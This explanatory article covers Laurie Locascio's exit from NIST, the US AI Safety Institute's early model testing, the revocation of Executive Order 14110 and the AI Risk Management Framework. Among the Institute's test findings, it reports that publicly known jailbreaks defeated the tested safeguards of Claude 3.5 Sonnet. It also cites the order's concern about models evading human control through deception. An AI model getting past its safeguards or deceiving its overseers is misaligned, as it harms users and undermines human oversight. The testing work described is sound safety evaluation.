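# Laurie Locascio's departure from NIST and what became of its AI safety work

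## Locascio's exit and the state of NIST's AI work at the end of 2024

Laurie Locascio is an American bioengineer who directed the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) from April 2022 to the end of December 2024. She then became head of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private body that coordinates the country's voluntary standards. While she was director, NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. It also began housing the new US AI Safety Institute (AISI), set up to test the most advanced AI models. She served under President Biden, who left office about three weeks after she did. The Trump administration revoked the executive order behind much of the AI work and has since renamed the institute.

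### A measurement agency takes on AI

NIST, which Congress created in 1901, is part of the Department of Commerce. Its main work is measurement. NIST scientists make sure that measurements from a factory scale or sensor can be traced back to the true kilogram or metre, and they run the atomic time service used to timestamp electronic stock trades. NIST staff also help private and international bodies write agreements between producers and users about how a product should perform, what it should work with or how safe it should be. Locascio called these documentary standards in *An Overview of the Budget Proposal*, her 2023 testimony to Congress. They are voluntary unless a law, contract or regulator adopts them. NIST is not a regulator and cannot order a company to do anything. It is also fairly small, with about 3,400 staff and a budget of just over $1.6 billion a year in early 2024, according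 to the technology news site VentureBeat.

NIST got its AI work from both Congress and the president. Congress ordered the AI RMF in the bipartisan AI Initiative Act, as the House Science Committee's *Lucas Congratulates NIST on Launch of AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) noted. In October 2023, Biden gave the agency tasks with deadlines in Executive Order 14110 (EO 14110), his main order on AI.

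In a July 2024 interview, Elizabeth Kelly, AISI's first director, explained why the institute was placed at NIST, which is not a regulator. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published the interview as *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024). Kelly argued that regulators already had authority over many uses of AI, such as loan and hiring decisions, but that the large models underlying those uses were newer and changed faster, and even their developers could not always explain the models' outputs. She wanted research, testing and guidance to inform one another, and NIST had the scientists to do that work. Her interviewer, Gregory Allen, suggested that guidance could influence developers even without legal force, because a bank's technology chief could ask Google or Microsoft whether it followed the guidance before buying a model. Kelly agreed. This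 arrangement depends on buyers asking and developers choosing to cooperate.

Locascio's own case was more commercial. In her May 2024 testimony, *Examining NIST's Priorities for 2025 and Beyond*, she said that people do not adopt technology they do not trust, and that a country that does not adopt a technology will not lead in it.

### From NIST to ANSI

Locascio trained in chemistry, bioengineering and toxicology and spent 31 years at NIST, starting as a research biomedical engineer. She later ran its Material Measurement Laboratory, then served as acting associate director for laboratory programs, the agency's second-highest post, according to *Laurie Locascio Confirmed as Director of NIST* (2022), a notice from the information standards body NISO. She left to become vice president for research at the University of Maryland's College Park and Baltimore campuses. Biden nominated her as NIST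 director in July 2021 and again in January 2022. The Senate confirmed her on 7 April 2022, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo swore her in on 19 April as the agency's 17th director.

ANSI's board elected Locascio president and chief executive at a special meeting on 7 October 2024, and ANSI announced the election the next day. ANSI's *Dr. Laurie E. Locascio Named President and CEO* (2024) describes the organisation as a private non-profit that administers and coordinates the US system of voluntary standards and conformity assessment (checking that products meet a standard). Its members include companies, trade associations, standards developers, government agencies and consumer groups. ANSI also represents the United States at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Locascio succeeded Joe Bhatia, who was retiring at the end of the year after almost two decades.

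Neither Locascio nor NIST publicly gave a reason for the move beyond the new job. In ANSI's announcement she expressed "the deepest respect" for the organisation and said she had worked with it throughout her career. She also announced the move on LinkedIn, where she thanked Bhatia, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Director to Step Down After Selection as ANSI CEO* (2024). The Commerce Department confirmed the exit and said she would keep running NIST, including its AI work, until she left, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NIST director to exit in January* (2024). ANSI named her four weeks before the presidential election, so the result could not have influenced her decision. Bhatia's retirement is enough to explain the January start. The NIST directorship is a presidential appointment, so she may have expected to lose the post anyway if the president changed, but that is a guess.

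Locascio's last day at NIST was 28 December 2024, according to NIST's January newsletter (2025). Charles Romine, who held her former laboratory programs post, became acting director. Craig Burkhardt, the Commerce Department's chief counsel for technology from 2003 to 2006, became deputy director in January 2025 and soon replaced Romine as acting director, according to NIST's *Our Leadership Team*. Axios (2025) reported on 10 February that President Trump had not yet nominated a permanent director. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, later reported that Arvind Raman, an engineering professor from Purdue University, had been confirmed to the post.

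### The institute on her last day

AISI was just over a year old when Locascio left. Vice President Kamala Harris and Raimondo had announced it in November 2023, and it began operating in early 2024. Kelly came from the White House, where she had helped write EO 14110. Her chief technology officer was Elham Tabassi, a long-serving NIST scientist. Her head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training chatbots on people's judgements of their answers.

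AISI was a small office, split between Washington and San Francisco. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) counted it among the more established national institutes, which it said had about 20 to 30 staff each, most of them technical experts. Their annual budgets were around $10 million, except for that of Britain's institute, which was about £50 million ($65 million).

Congress gave AISI $10 million in the fiscal 2024 spending law, which Biden signed in March 2024, according to the political news site Ripon Advance. In July the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal agencies' technology, added $10 million, according to MeriTalk. The administration asked for $50 million for fiscal 2025 to cover both AISI and the tasks the executive order gave NIST. Congress had not approved that request when CSIS wrote in October.

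A consortium of more than 280 companies, universities and civil society groups surrounded this core. *AI Innovation Lab* (Tabassi, 2024), a set of slides for NIST's advisory committee, listed the consortium's five working groups: risk management for generative AI, synthetic content, capability evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), and safety and security. AISI had also published draft guidance in July 2024 on preventing deliberate misuse of advanced models, with seven objectives and 21 recommended practices.

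#### Testing agreements and first results

On 29 August 2024 AISI signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says the memoranda set up AISI's access to each company's major new models before and after public release, and that AISI planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies. Testing under the memoranda built on voluntary commitments the companies had made to the White House.

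Two joint tests with Britain's AI Safety Institute followed before Locascio left. The first covered Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* appeared on 19 November, four weeks after the model's release. The second covered OpenAI's o1, and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* appeared on 18 December, ten days before her departure. The institutes gave each company their findings before its model was released. Britain's institute had already tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, as Anthropic's Jack Clark noted in a post quoted in TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

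The two institutes ran separate tests and compared each new model with a few earlier ones.

| Test (and which institute ran it) | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges, share solved (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| "Apprentice"-level cybersecurity tasks, share solved (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
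| Improving a machine-learning model, where 100% is the most that humans achieved (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering tasks, success rate (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning tasks, success rate (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Many of these gaps are too small to mean much. Claude solved 13 of the 40 public challenges and the best earlier model solved 14, a difference of 2.5 percentage points. NIST warned that the smaller differences might fall within the margin of error. The clearest gain came from o1, which solved 18 challenges, including three cryptography problems that no other model had solved. The version of o1 that the institutes received had trouble using software tools, so its scores may understate what the model could do.

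Two other findings matter more for safety. In biology, Claude mostly scored well below human experts on multiple-choice research questions, but it sometimes beat them when AISI's testers connected it to bioinformatics software. In most cases, publicly known jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) also defeated the version of Claude's safeguards that AISI tested. NIST called the results of both exercises preliminary and cited limited time and resources. AISI had a few dozen people, probably too few to cover every field involved, and for o1 it borrowed experts from the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security.

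#### Partners abroad and an uncertain footing at home

Raimondo had launched an international network of AI safety institutes at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. ANSI (2024) reported that the network first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November, with the United States as its first chair. The other members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Most were at an early stage, and CSIS noted that Kenya and Australia had not clearly said whether they would set up an institute.

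The network's first joint exercise was modest too. In October and November, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model through three public benchmarks. In its account of the pilot, NIST acknowledged that some of these benchmarks were probably already too easy for current models. The aim was to learn how to test together, and the scores mattered little.

No law specifically authorised AISI. On 21 October 2024, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and other developers asked Congress in a letter to authorise the institute before the end of the year. Congress did not, so when Locascio left, AISI still depended on a president's direction and annual budget decisions.

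### How much of this was Locascio's work

Press coverage of her exit tended to list the AI programmes among her achievements. FedScoop's *NIST Director Laurie Locascio to depart in January* said she had "overseen" the creation of the institute and its consortium and the publication of the AI RMF. "Overseen" is roughly accurate, though it is a weaker claim than it may seem.

The AI RMF was well under way when Locascio arrived. NIST had been developing it since July 2021, according to FedScoop's *NIST targeting early 2023 launch of new AI risk management framework*. On 29 March 2022, three weeks before Locascio took office, Alondra Nelson (2022) of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy congratulated Tabassi and her team on a "remarkable" draft. At the launch in January 2023, Nelson (2023) thanked Raimondo and Locascio for their leadership, and Tabassi's team for producing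 the document. Locascio herself told Congress in 2023 that the framework came out of "efforts begun in 2021". She oversaw the last nine months of its development and its publication.

She had even less to do with the decision to create AISI. The Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, from February 2024, says the institute was set up at Biden's direction, and Raimondo named Kelly and Tabassi to run it. In the same release, Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, said Kelly would be building the institute "under Secretary Raimondo's leadership". Raimondo also picked the next five senior staff, including Christiano, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Locascio supplied a short statement of support each time. AISI was formally part of Locascio's agency, but Kelly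 was referring to Raimondo when she mentioned "my boss" in her CSIS interview.

Locascio can fairly take credit for keeping the work going with very little money. Congress had cut NIST's budget for fiscal 2024, and she froze hiring, let students and postdoctoral researchers go and trimmed some programmes. Even so, she told the House Science Committee in May 2024 that NIST was on track to meet all its deadlines under EO 14110, and in late July Kelly said that none had been missed. Locascio also argued for the institute in public. She told the committee that she was "proud" to have it at NIST, and GSA (2024), the federal agency that announced the July funding, quoted her as saying that the science of AI safety was "critical to the future of our economic and national security".

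AI was still a small part of her job, at least by budget. The budget request she defended in May 2024 included $50 million for AI and $311.5 million for NIST's buildings, where leaking roofs had destroyed microscopes worth millions of dollars. She also oversaw the distribution of more than $8 billion in semiconductor funding, according to MeriTalk. Taylor (2024) reported in *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges* that Frank Lucas, the committee's Republican chairman, praised the AI work at that hearing but worried that new duties would pull a thinly stretched agency away from its core programmes. Locascio worried about money for AISI. Without more, she said, "it will be very, very tough moving forward" (Axios, 2024).

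## The revocation of Executive Order 14110 and what survived it

President Trump revoked EO 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and 23 days after Locascio left NIST. The revocation ended some duties, most importantly a requirement that developers of the largest AI models report to the government. It affected NIST's own work much less, because NIST had already published most of what Biden had asked for and had other legal grounds for continuing.

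### What revoking an order undoes

An executive order is a written instruction from the president, usually to federal officials. It has legal force only if the president is using powers that come from the Constitution or Congress, as Richards explained in *Executive Orders* (2021), a guide for the Congressional Research Service. A president cannot use an order to spend money that Congress has not approved, and the next president can generally revoke it. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives an example. In 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell their employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the order in 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton's in 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush's in 2009.

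President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) assigned most of NIST's tasks to the commerce secretary, "acting through the Director" of NIST, and set deadlines. The order was subject to existing law and available funding, and it gave nobody a right to sue if an agency failed to comply.

Once Trump revoked the order, NIST no longer had to finish the tasks still open under it, but it could continue any that a statute allowed. The revocation did not withdraw documents that agencies had already published. To undo that work, the administration had to get the agencies to withdraw or rewrite it.

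### What Biden asked NIST to produce

Most of NIST's tasks were due within 270 days of the order, by 26 July 2024. That day NIST released three final documents and one draft. It also released Dioptra, free software for testing how well AI systems withstand attacks, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024).

Several tasks in the order concerned what Biden called dual-use foundation models, meaning large, general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. His examples were models that make it much easier for non-experts to build biological or nuclear weapons, that enable powerful cyberattacks, or that evade human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

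| Task in EO 14110 | NIST's document | When Locascio left | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI companion to the AI RMF | Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) | Final, July 2024 | No known change |
| Secure software guidance for generative AI and dual-use models | Companion to NIST's Secure Software Development Framework | Final, July 2024 | No known change |
| Guidance on testing and managing dangerous models | *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1) | First draft, July 2024 | Second draft, January 2025; no known final version |
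| Report on synthetic content, such as AI-generated images | *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (AI 100-4) | Final, November 2024 | No known change |
| Plan for international AI standards | *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (AI 100-5) | Final, July 2024 | Reissued with small edits, April 2025 |

NIST also had smaller tasks. Its *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists draft guidelines for a privacy technique and work with synthetic DNA companies so they could screen orders for dangerous sequences.

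The misuse guidance was the main unfinished item. Kelly's claim that NIST had missed none of the order's deadlines is true of this guidance only if a draft counts as meeting the deadline. AISI issued the second draft on 15 January 2025, after Locascio had left and five days before the revocation. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* describes new appendices on cyber, chemical and biological misuse. AISI also put more weight on "marginal risk", meaning the harm people could do with a model beyond what they could already do without it.

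In its request for comments, NIST had presented this draft as a response to EO 14110. It nevertheless kept the consultation open until 15 March, almost two months after the order was revoked, and the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil liberties group, sent comments that month. There is little evidence of what happened next. An update to Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024), an article on a trade website, describes the draft as still active in August 2025. The loss of a presidential deadline may have slowed the draft, but so may the later upheaval at the institute.

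Dunietz, Tabassi and colleagues (2024) quoted EO 14110 at length in the abstract of the July 2024 version of NIST's AI standards plan and presented the plan as fulfilling the order. When NIST reissued the plan in April 2025, Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts (2025) left the order out of the abstract and described the changes as "minor editorial updates". A 2026 NIST report on measuring the effects of AI standards still cites the plan.

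Trump even added to NIST's secure software work. In a June 2025 cybersecurity order (Federal Register, 2025), he gave NIST until 1 August to form an industry consortium. The consortium would help NIST show companies how to apply the Secure Software Development Framework, the general guide on which NIST had based its AI version.

Trump's revocation ended some follow-up duties. Biden's order had called for a progress report on the standards plan within 180 days of the plan's completion, which made it due around 22 January 2025, two days after the revocation. The White House budget office was also supposed to follow NIST's synthetic content work with rules for labelling the government's own images, video and text, so that the public could tell they were genuine.

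### From the revocation to the AI Action Plan

Trump revoked EO 14110 through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda at once, according to the White House's *Executive Order 14236* (2025). EO 14110 was 59th on the list. The opening of *Executive Order 14148* is about diversity programmes, the border, climate policy and inflation, and Trump gave no reason there that was specific to AI. He told two senior economic and domestic policy advisers to review everything agencies had done under the cancelled orders and to "rescind, replace, or amend" it as appropriate.

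The next day, 21 January, NIST created a web page, *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions*, that lists the mandates for its AI work. The current version starts with acts of Congress and marks EO 14110 as rescinded.

On 23 January Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which dealt only with AI and made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). Trump ordered his science adviser, his AI and cryptocurrency adviser and his national security adviser to review all actions taken under EO 14110. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind any of their actions that the advisers found to conflict with the new policy, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". He also gave the budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda on how federal agencies use and buy AI.

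ML Strategies (2025), a Washington consultancy, wrote the next day that this order had clarified the fate of work done under EO 14110. Trump had set up a process for deciding what to keep, but the fate of NIST's work remained partly unclear because neither of his January orders mentioned the agency or any of its documents.

The two orders are easy to confuse, partly because the White House confused them itself. Its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), credits the 23 January order with revoking EO 14110, but that order already refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110". The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), Trump's formal notice to Congress in March, also gives the earlier order as the source of the revocation.

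In Executive Order 14179, Trump also gave the same three advisers 180 days to write a plan for carrying out the new policy, which became the AI Action Plan. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy led the work and drew on more than 10,000 public comments, according to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026). The White House published the plan on 23 July 2025. It has three parts, on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.

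### Trump's reasons and the case for the order

Trump had promised during his campaign to repeal EO 14110, Route Fifty reported in *Trump signs AI executive order* (2025). In its fact sheet, the White House called the order "dangerous" and argued that it put unnecessary burdens on companies and gave the government too much control over how they developed AI. The White House also wanted AI to be free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Route Fifty reported that many people expected the anti-bias parts of Biden's policy to get particular scrutiny. The Action Plan later recommended removing some of the language on social issues from NIST's AI RMF, which Biden had listed in EO 14110's section on equity and civil rights among the steps his administration had already taken.

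The complaint about burdens does not fit NIST's documents very well, since companies were free to ignore them. It fits the reporting requirement better, though companies only had to disclose information and did not need permission to train or release a model. The administration had more reason to worry about the binding rules the order could lead to. Biden had called for "rigorous regulation" to protect people from discrimination. He had also told officials to work AI RMF guidance into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, and then to take steps to make suitable parts mandatory.

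Biden argued in the order's opening section that the country could gain AI's benefits only by reducing its risks. He wanted developers and the government to test systems before people used them and to keep monitoring them afterwards. Locascio's argument that adoption depends on trust also supports keeping the order. If she was right, good testing would help American companies sell AI. Revoking the order also made it harder for the government to know which companies were training the most powerful models and how well they were protecting them. That seems the more serious objection to the revocation, because voluntary guidance could not fully replace a duty to report.

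### What fell and what stood

The revocation did not abolish NIST's AI safety work. The AI RMF, the institute and the reporting duty had different legal bases, and only the reporting duty depended directly on EO 14110.

| Programme | Legal footing | Effect of the revocation |
|---|---|---|
| AI RMF | National AI Initiative Act of 2020 | Stood |
| The institute | Decision of the Commerce Department | Stood, but lost the order's backing |
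| Reporting by developers of large models | EO 14110, using the Defense Production Act | Fell |

The AI RMF had the strongest legal basis. The 2020 act that ordered it became law in January 2021, and Congress repeated the instruction in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, according to NIST. A president cannot cancel either law with an executive order. But the laws protect the existence of a framework more than its wording, so the administration could still seek to change its contents.

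AISI was more exposed. Biden's order gave tasks to the commerce secretary and to NIST but did not create the institute, so revoking the order did not close it. But NIST had written in *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) that it set up AISI to continue work "set in motion by the E.O." AISI did keep one presidential mandate, from an October 2024 national security memorandum that EO 14110 had called for. In it, Biden named AISI as the government's main contact with AI developers for voluntary model testing. Trump did not revoke that memorandum on 20 January, but in Executive Order 14148 he told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend which to rescind. Congress had not authorised AISI by law, although the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee had approved a bill for a similar centre in 2024. Commerce Secretary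 Howard Lutnick could therefore restructure and rename the institute in June 2025 without asking Congress.

The reporting duty, by contrast, depended on the order. Biden had used the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, to make the commerce secretary collect information from AI developers. Until the secretary set other thresholds, the duty covered any model whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Developers had to disclose their training plans, their security measures, who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) and the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. Trump's revocation removed the instruction to collect this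 information but left the Defense Production Act in place, so a later president could try to restore the duty with a new order.

The revocation also left NIST's influence more dependent on companies choosing to follow its advice. Under the order, developers were supposed to report the results of tests based on NIST's red-teaming guidance, which would have given that guidance a role in a compulsory system. The plan to make parts of the infrastructure guidelines mandatory might have done the same for the AI RMF. Some companies probably had reason to follow NIST's advice anyway. MGM Law, a law firm advising architects and engineers, said NIST's recommendations might still spread across the industry.

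Many of the same topics later returned under Trump's policy. NIST's list of Action Plan tasks includes AI evaluations, secure software, synthetic media in court cases and protection against biological threats, all close to work that Biden had ordered. In February 2026, NIST (2026) still named testing and resources for managing AI risks among its priorities. But the emphasis had changed. Biden had asked for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, while in slides presented in March, NIST (2026) put faster development and adoption first, alongside reliable measurement and a national capacity to evaluate AI systems quickly.

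## The AI Risk Management Framework and Locascio's later work on standards

The AI RMF remained in place after the revocation of EO 14110, but the Trump administration separately used its AI Action Plan to seek changes to the framework's wording. NIST has since been working on a revision, but the version Locascio launched in January 2023 was apparently still current in December 2026.

### How the framework works

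NIST (2023) wrote the AI RMF for organisations of any size, in any sector. The framework starts from the ways AI differs from ordinary software. The data behind a model can change over time, sometimes without warning, which may make the model work less well. AI systems are often so complex that failures are hard to notice or fix. Much of the risk also depends on who runs a system and where they use it.

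The first part of the document sets out seven traits of trustworthy AI. A system should be valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; protective of privacy; and fair, with harmful bias managed. NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the rest, since a system that gives wrong answers is of little use even if it is private and transparent. The traits can conflict. For example, a simple model may be easier to explain but less accurate. NIST leaves such choices to each organisation.

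The second part, the core, has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST divides them into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes a result to aim for without prescribing a method, and a separate playbook suggests ways to achieve it.

Suppose a water utility wants an AI model to decide which old pipes to replace first.

- **Govern.** The utility decides who answers for the model, who can switch it off and how much risk is acceptable. It also sets terms for the company supplying the model. This function applies throughout the process.
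- **Map.** Staff write down what the model is for, whom its mistakes could hurt and where its data came from. They discover that it learned from repair records, which depend on residents reporting leaks. Residents of some districts rarely do.
- **Measure.** Staff run the model on past years and count how many burst pipes it would have predicted. It does well across the city but misses many bursts in the districts with few reports.
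- **Manage.** The utility can improve the data, keep inspecting those districts on the old schedule or drop the model. If it goes ahead, staff keep comparing predictions with real bursts, because new sensors or a hard winter could change the results.

The AI RMF does not set an acceptable error rate. The utility could follow all four functions, learn that the model misses half the bursts and still use it. NIST also does not inspect or certify anyone's work. This flexibility lets a bank and a water company use the same document, but customers can learn little about how safe a company's product is from its claim to follow the AI RMF.

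NIST also writes profiles, which apply the framework to a particular technology or setting. Its generative AI profile of July 2024 covers 12 risks, including confabulation (false statements that a model presents confidently), leaks of private data, help with chemical or biological weapons, and weak information security. The profile lists just over 200 suggested actions under the framework's four functions. One is to check the sources and citations a model gives, before and after release.

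### The order to remove three subjects

The Action Plan's authors told NIST to revise the framework to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change", as NIST (2026) quoted the instruction in slides for its advisory committee. The framework's executive summary does not name any of these subjects. It does discuss "inequitable" outcomes, sustainability and harm to the environment, so NIST has to decide how far the instruction reaches. These are the main provisions in question:

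| Provision | What NIST asks for | Does the instruction cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 3 and 3.1 | Priority for workforce diversity, equity and inclusion, and a diverse team behind decisions about risk | Yes |
| Map 1.2 | Demographic diversity among the people who define a system's context | Probably |
| Measure 2.11 | Tests for fairness and bias | Unclear |
| Measure 2.12 | Assessment of environmental impact | Unclear, since climate change is only one such impact |
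| Generative AI profile: information integrity | Action against false or misleading content, including misinformation | The subject is covered, but the plan names only the framework |
| Generative AI profile: environmental impacts | Attention to the energy and other resources that models use | Unclear, for both reasons |

If NIST cut all four of the subcategories listed here, the framework would still have its four functions and 68 of its 72 subcategories. The profile could lose more, because information integrity and environmental impacts are two of its 12 risks.

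The Action Plan put the instruction in a section on free speech and argued that government policy should not interfere with free expression in AI systems. This concern has some merit, because people disagree in good faith about what counts as misinformation, and a company hoping for federal contracts might treat even voluntary advice as a reason to block lawful opinions. Workforce diversity is also an odd priority for a measurement agency, and some companies might take the rest of the framework more seriously without it.

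But generative models make it easy to produce convincing falsehoods, and developers have to deal with that whatever NIST calls it. Bias testing is often accuracy testing done group by group. The water utility needs to know that its model misses bursts in certain districts, whether or not anyone there cares about diversity policy. A mixed team might also have spotted the problem sooner, for instance if a member came from a district where people rarely report leaks.

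How the change was made may matter more than which words were deleted. NIST wrote version 1.0 after a formal request for information, three workshops and public comments on two drafts. Companies with competing interests could accept the result partly because no politician had dictated it. If one administration can remove subjects it dislikes, the next can restore them or remove others. Because the framework is voluntary, NIST depends heavily on its reputation for neutrality.

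### Where the revision stands

NIST planned from the start to update the AI RMF, which it called a "living document," and expected to formally review it, with public input, by 2028. In its March 2026 slides, NIST listed a revised version as future work, and in August its resource site still described the revision as in progress. No draft is known to have appeared by early December. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, the project's main page, offered only version 1.0 in June, although some blogs have announced a version 2.0.

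The revised framework may get a new name. An order of 29 September 2026 requires federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" (SI). NIST updated its topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), the next day but still listed the AI Risk Management Framework under its existing name. On 9 November, however, NIST (2026) released a draft guide to attacks on machine-learning systems that uses "SI" throughout.

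NIST is still building on version 1.0 of the framework. On 7 April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. The profile will point operators towards specific practices "to consider" when they use AI. The concept note returns to a subject covered by EO 14110, but does not include that order's plan for mandatory rules.

Another draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), came out on 7 August and builds on the AI RMF's call for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a four-stage method that organisations can use to design tests for their own purposes. The method should help with the measure function, where the AI RMF specifies what organisations should find out but not exactly how.

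The White House asked NIST to remove three subjects from the AI RMF, but NIST may also need to make a much larger change to address agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Craig Schlenoff, who heads NIST's AI research, measurement and standards division, said in a July 2026 keynote that governance approaches designed for predictive AI are "brittle" when people apply them to agents (Schlenoff, 2026, *The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST’s AI Initiatives*). He noted that no consensus standards for agents existed yet. The water utility's model only ranks pipes, and an engineer can overrule it. An agent that could also hire contractors and shut valves would need limits on its access and a way to stop it quickly.

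### How voluntary guidance gains force

State legislatures have given NIST's guidance some legal weight. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It protects a company from liability if the company discovers a violation through internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. NIST could therefore change the Texas benchmark by editing the profile, without a vote in Texas. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires organisations that let AI control critical infrastructure to write a risk management policy that takes into account the AI RMF or a comparable standard.

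Colorado's AI act, as passed in 2024, went further. It required companies using AI for important decisions, such as hiring or lending, to run a risk management programme, and the AI RMF was one of the standards for judging that programme. Following the framework could also help a company defend itself if it found and fixed a violation. But the legislature postponed the act in 2025, before it took effect, and lawmakers kept debating its contents, so Texas's law is the safer example of one that companies can rely on.

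All three legislatures accepted alternatives to NIST's guidance, mainly international standards. Two of these came out in 2023, the same year as the AI RMF, according to Schlenoff's timeline. ISO/IEC 23894, published in February, gives guidance on managing AI risk. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and outside auditors can certify that a company meets them. ISO/IEC 42005, on impact assessments, and ISO/IEC 42006, on the auditors themselves, followed in 2025. NIST publishes "crosswalks" that match parts of the AI RMF to other standards, so a company can reuse much of its work. If NIST changes the framework, it will probably have to update some of these crosswalks.

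American companies have told the White House that they value this influence abroad. Schlenoff quoted several of their 2025 submissions on the Action Plan. IBM called it "imperative" to keep using the AI RMF to bring allies' AI policies closer to American ones, and PepsiCo credited the framework with persuading other countries to adopt flexible, risk-based rules. NIST picked these quotations for its own presentation, so they are not a fair sample of opinion, but they suggest that some large companies saw the framework as commercially useful and were not asking the government to drop it.

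### Locascio on AI at ANSI

Locascio has no formal role in revising the AI RMF, and at ANSI she leaves writing standards to other organisations. In *Standards and Innovation*, a 2026 interview for the International Federation of Standards Users (IFAN), she explained that ANSI accredits hundreds of these organisations and brings industry, government and academics together when a new technology needs standards. She has much more influence over which problems people work on than over what they decide.

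She has made AI one of ANSI's priorities. At an October 2025 event on the updated US standards strategy, she named AI and post-quantum cryptography (encryption meant to withstand quantum computers) as the next stage of standards work (Beard, *Former NIST Director Locascio emphasizes importance of standards in innovation*, 2025). In February she said on another podcast that AI "has exploded" and was already changing economies (ANSI, *Why Standards Matter Now*, 2026).

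Locascio's main worry is that standards take too long to develop. Consensus standards can take years, because people with different interests have to agree on them, and by then an AI standard may describe systems that hardly anyone uses. She told IFAN that the standards system needed faster procedures, a wider range of tools and more participants, including start-ups. She did not want these changes to lower quality. Speeding up the process while adding participants will be difficult, since consulting more people usually takes longer.

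NIST is testing one possible answer in its "zero drafts" project. Its staff collect comments and write a thorough first draft, which they plan to hand to a standards organisation once it is finished. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) publicised the first full draft, which contains templates for telling the public about AI systems. The committee that receives a draft can start from existing text, but it still has to reach consensus.

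Locascio also warned IFAN that without international cooperation, countries would end up with incompatible standards, and companies would pay for duplicate testing and take longer to bring products to market. She advised companies to join standards committees early, because adapting to rules that others have written costs more. ANSI's *Standards Are Strategic* (2026) made this advice the main point of its summary. The advice is good for a large company, but a start-up may not be able to spare an engineer for years of meetings, which is one reason big firms can end up with too much influence over voluntary standards.

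The 2026 Innovation Summit in Denver was ANSI's most visible AI event under Locascio. Its free conference on 29 July was split between AI and quantum technology. ANSI (2026) quoted Locascio in its programme announcement as saying that standards could "accelerate—not just govern" the adoption of AI. She had made much the same argument to Congress while she was director of NIST.

One panel discussed a newly approved framework for managing risks from the most advanced general-purpose models. The panelists came from NIST, Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, and the moderator was the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers. The other panel discussed AI agents. August Gweon, a policy lawyer at Anthropic, moderated it, and the speakers came from IBM Research and two security organisations.

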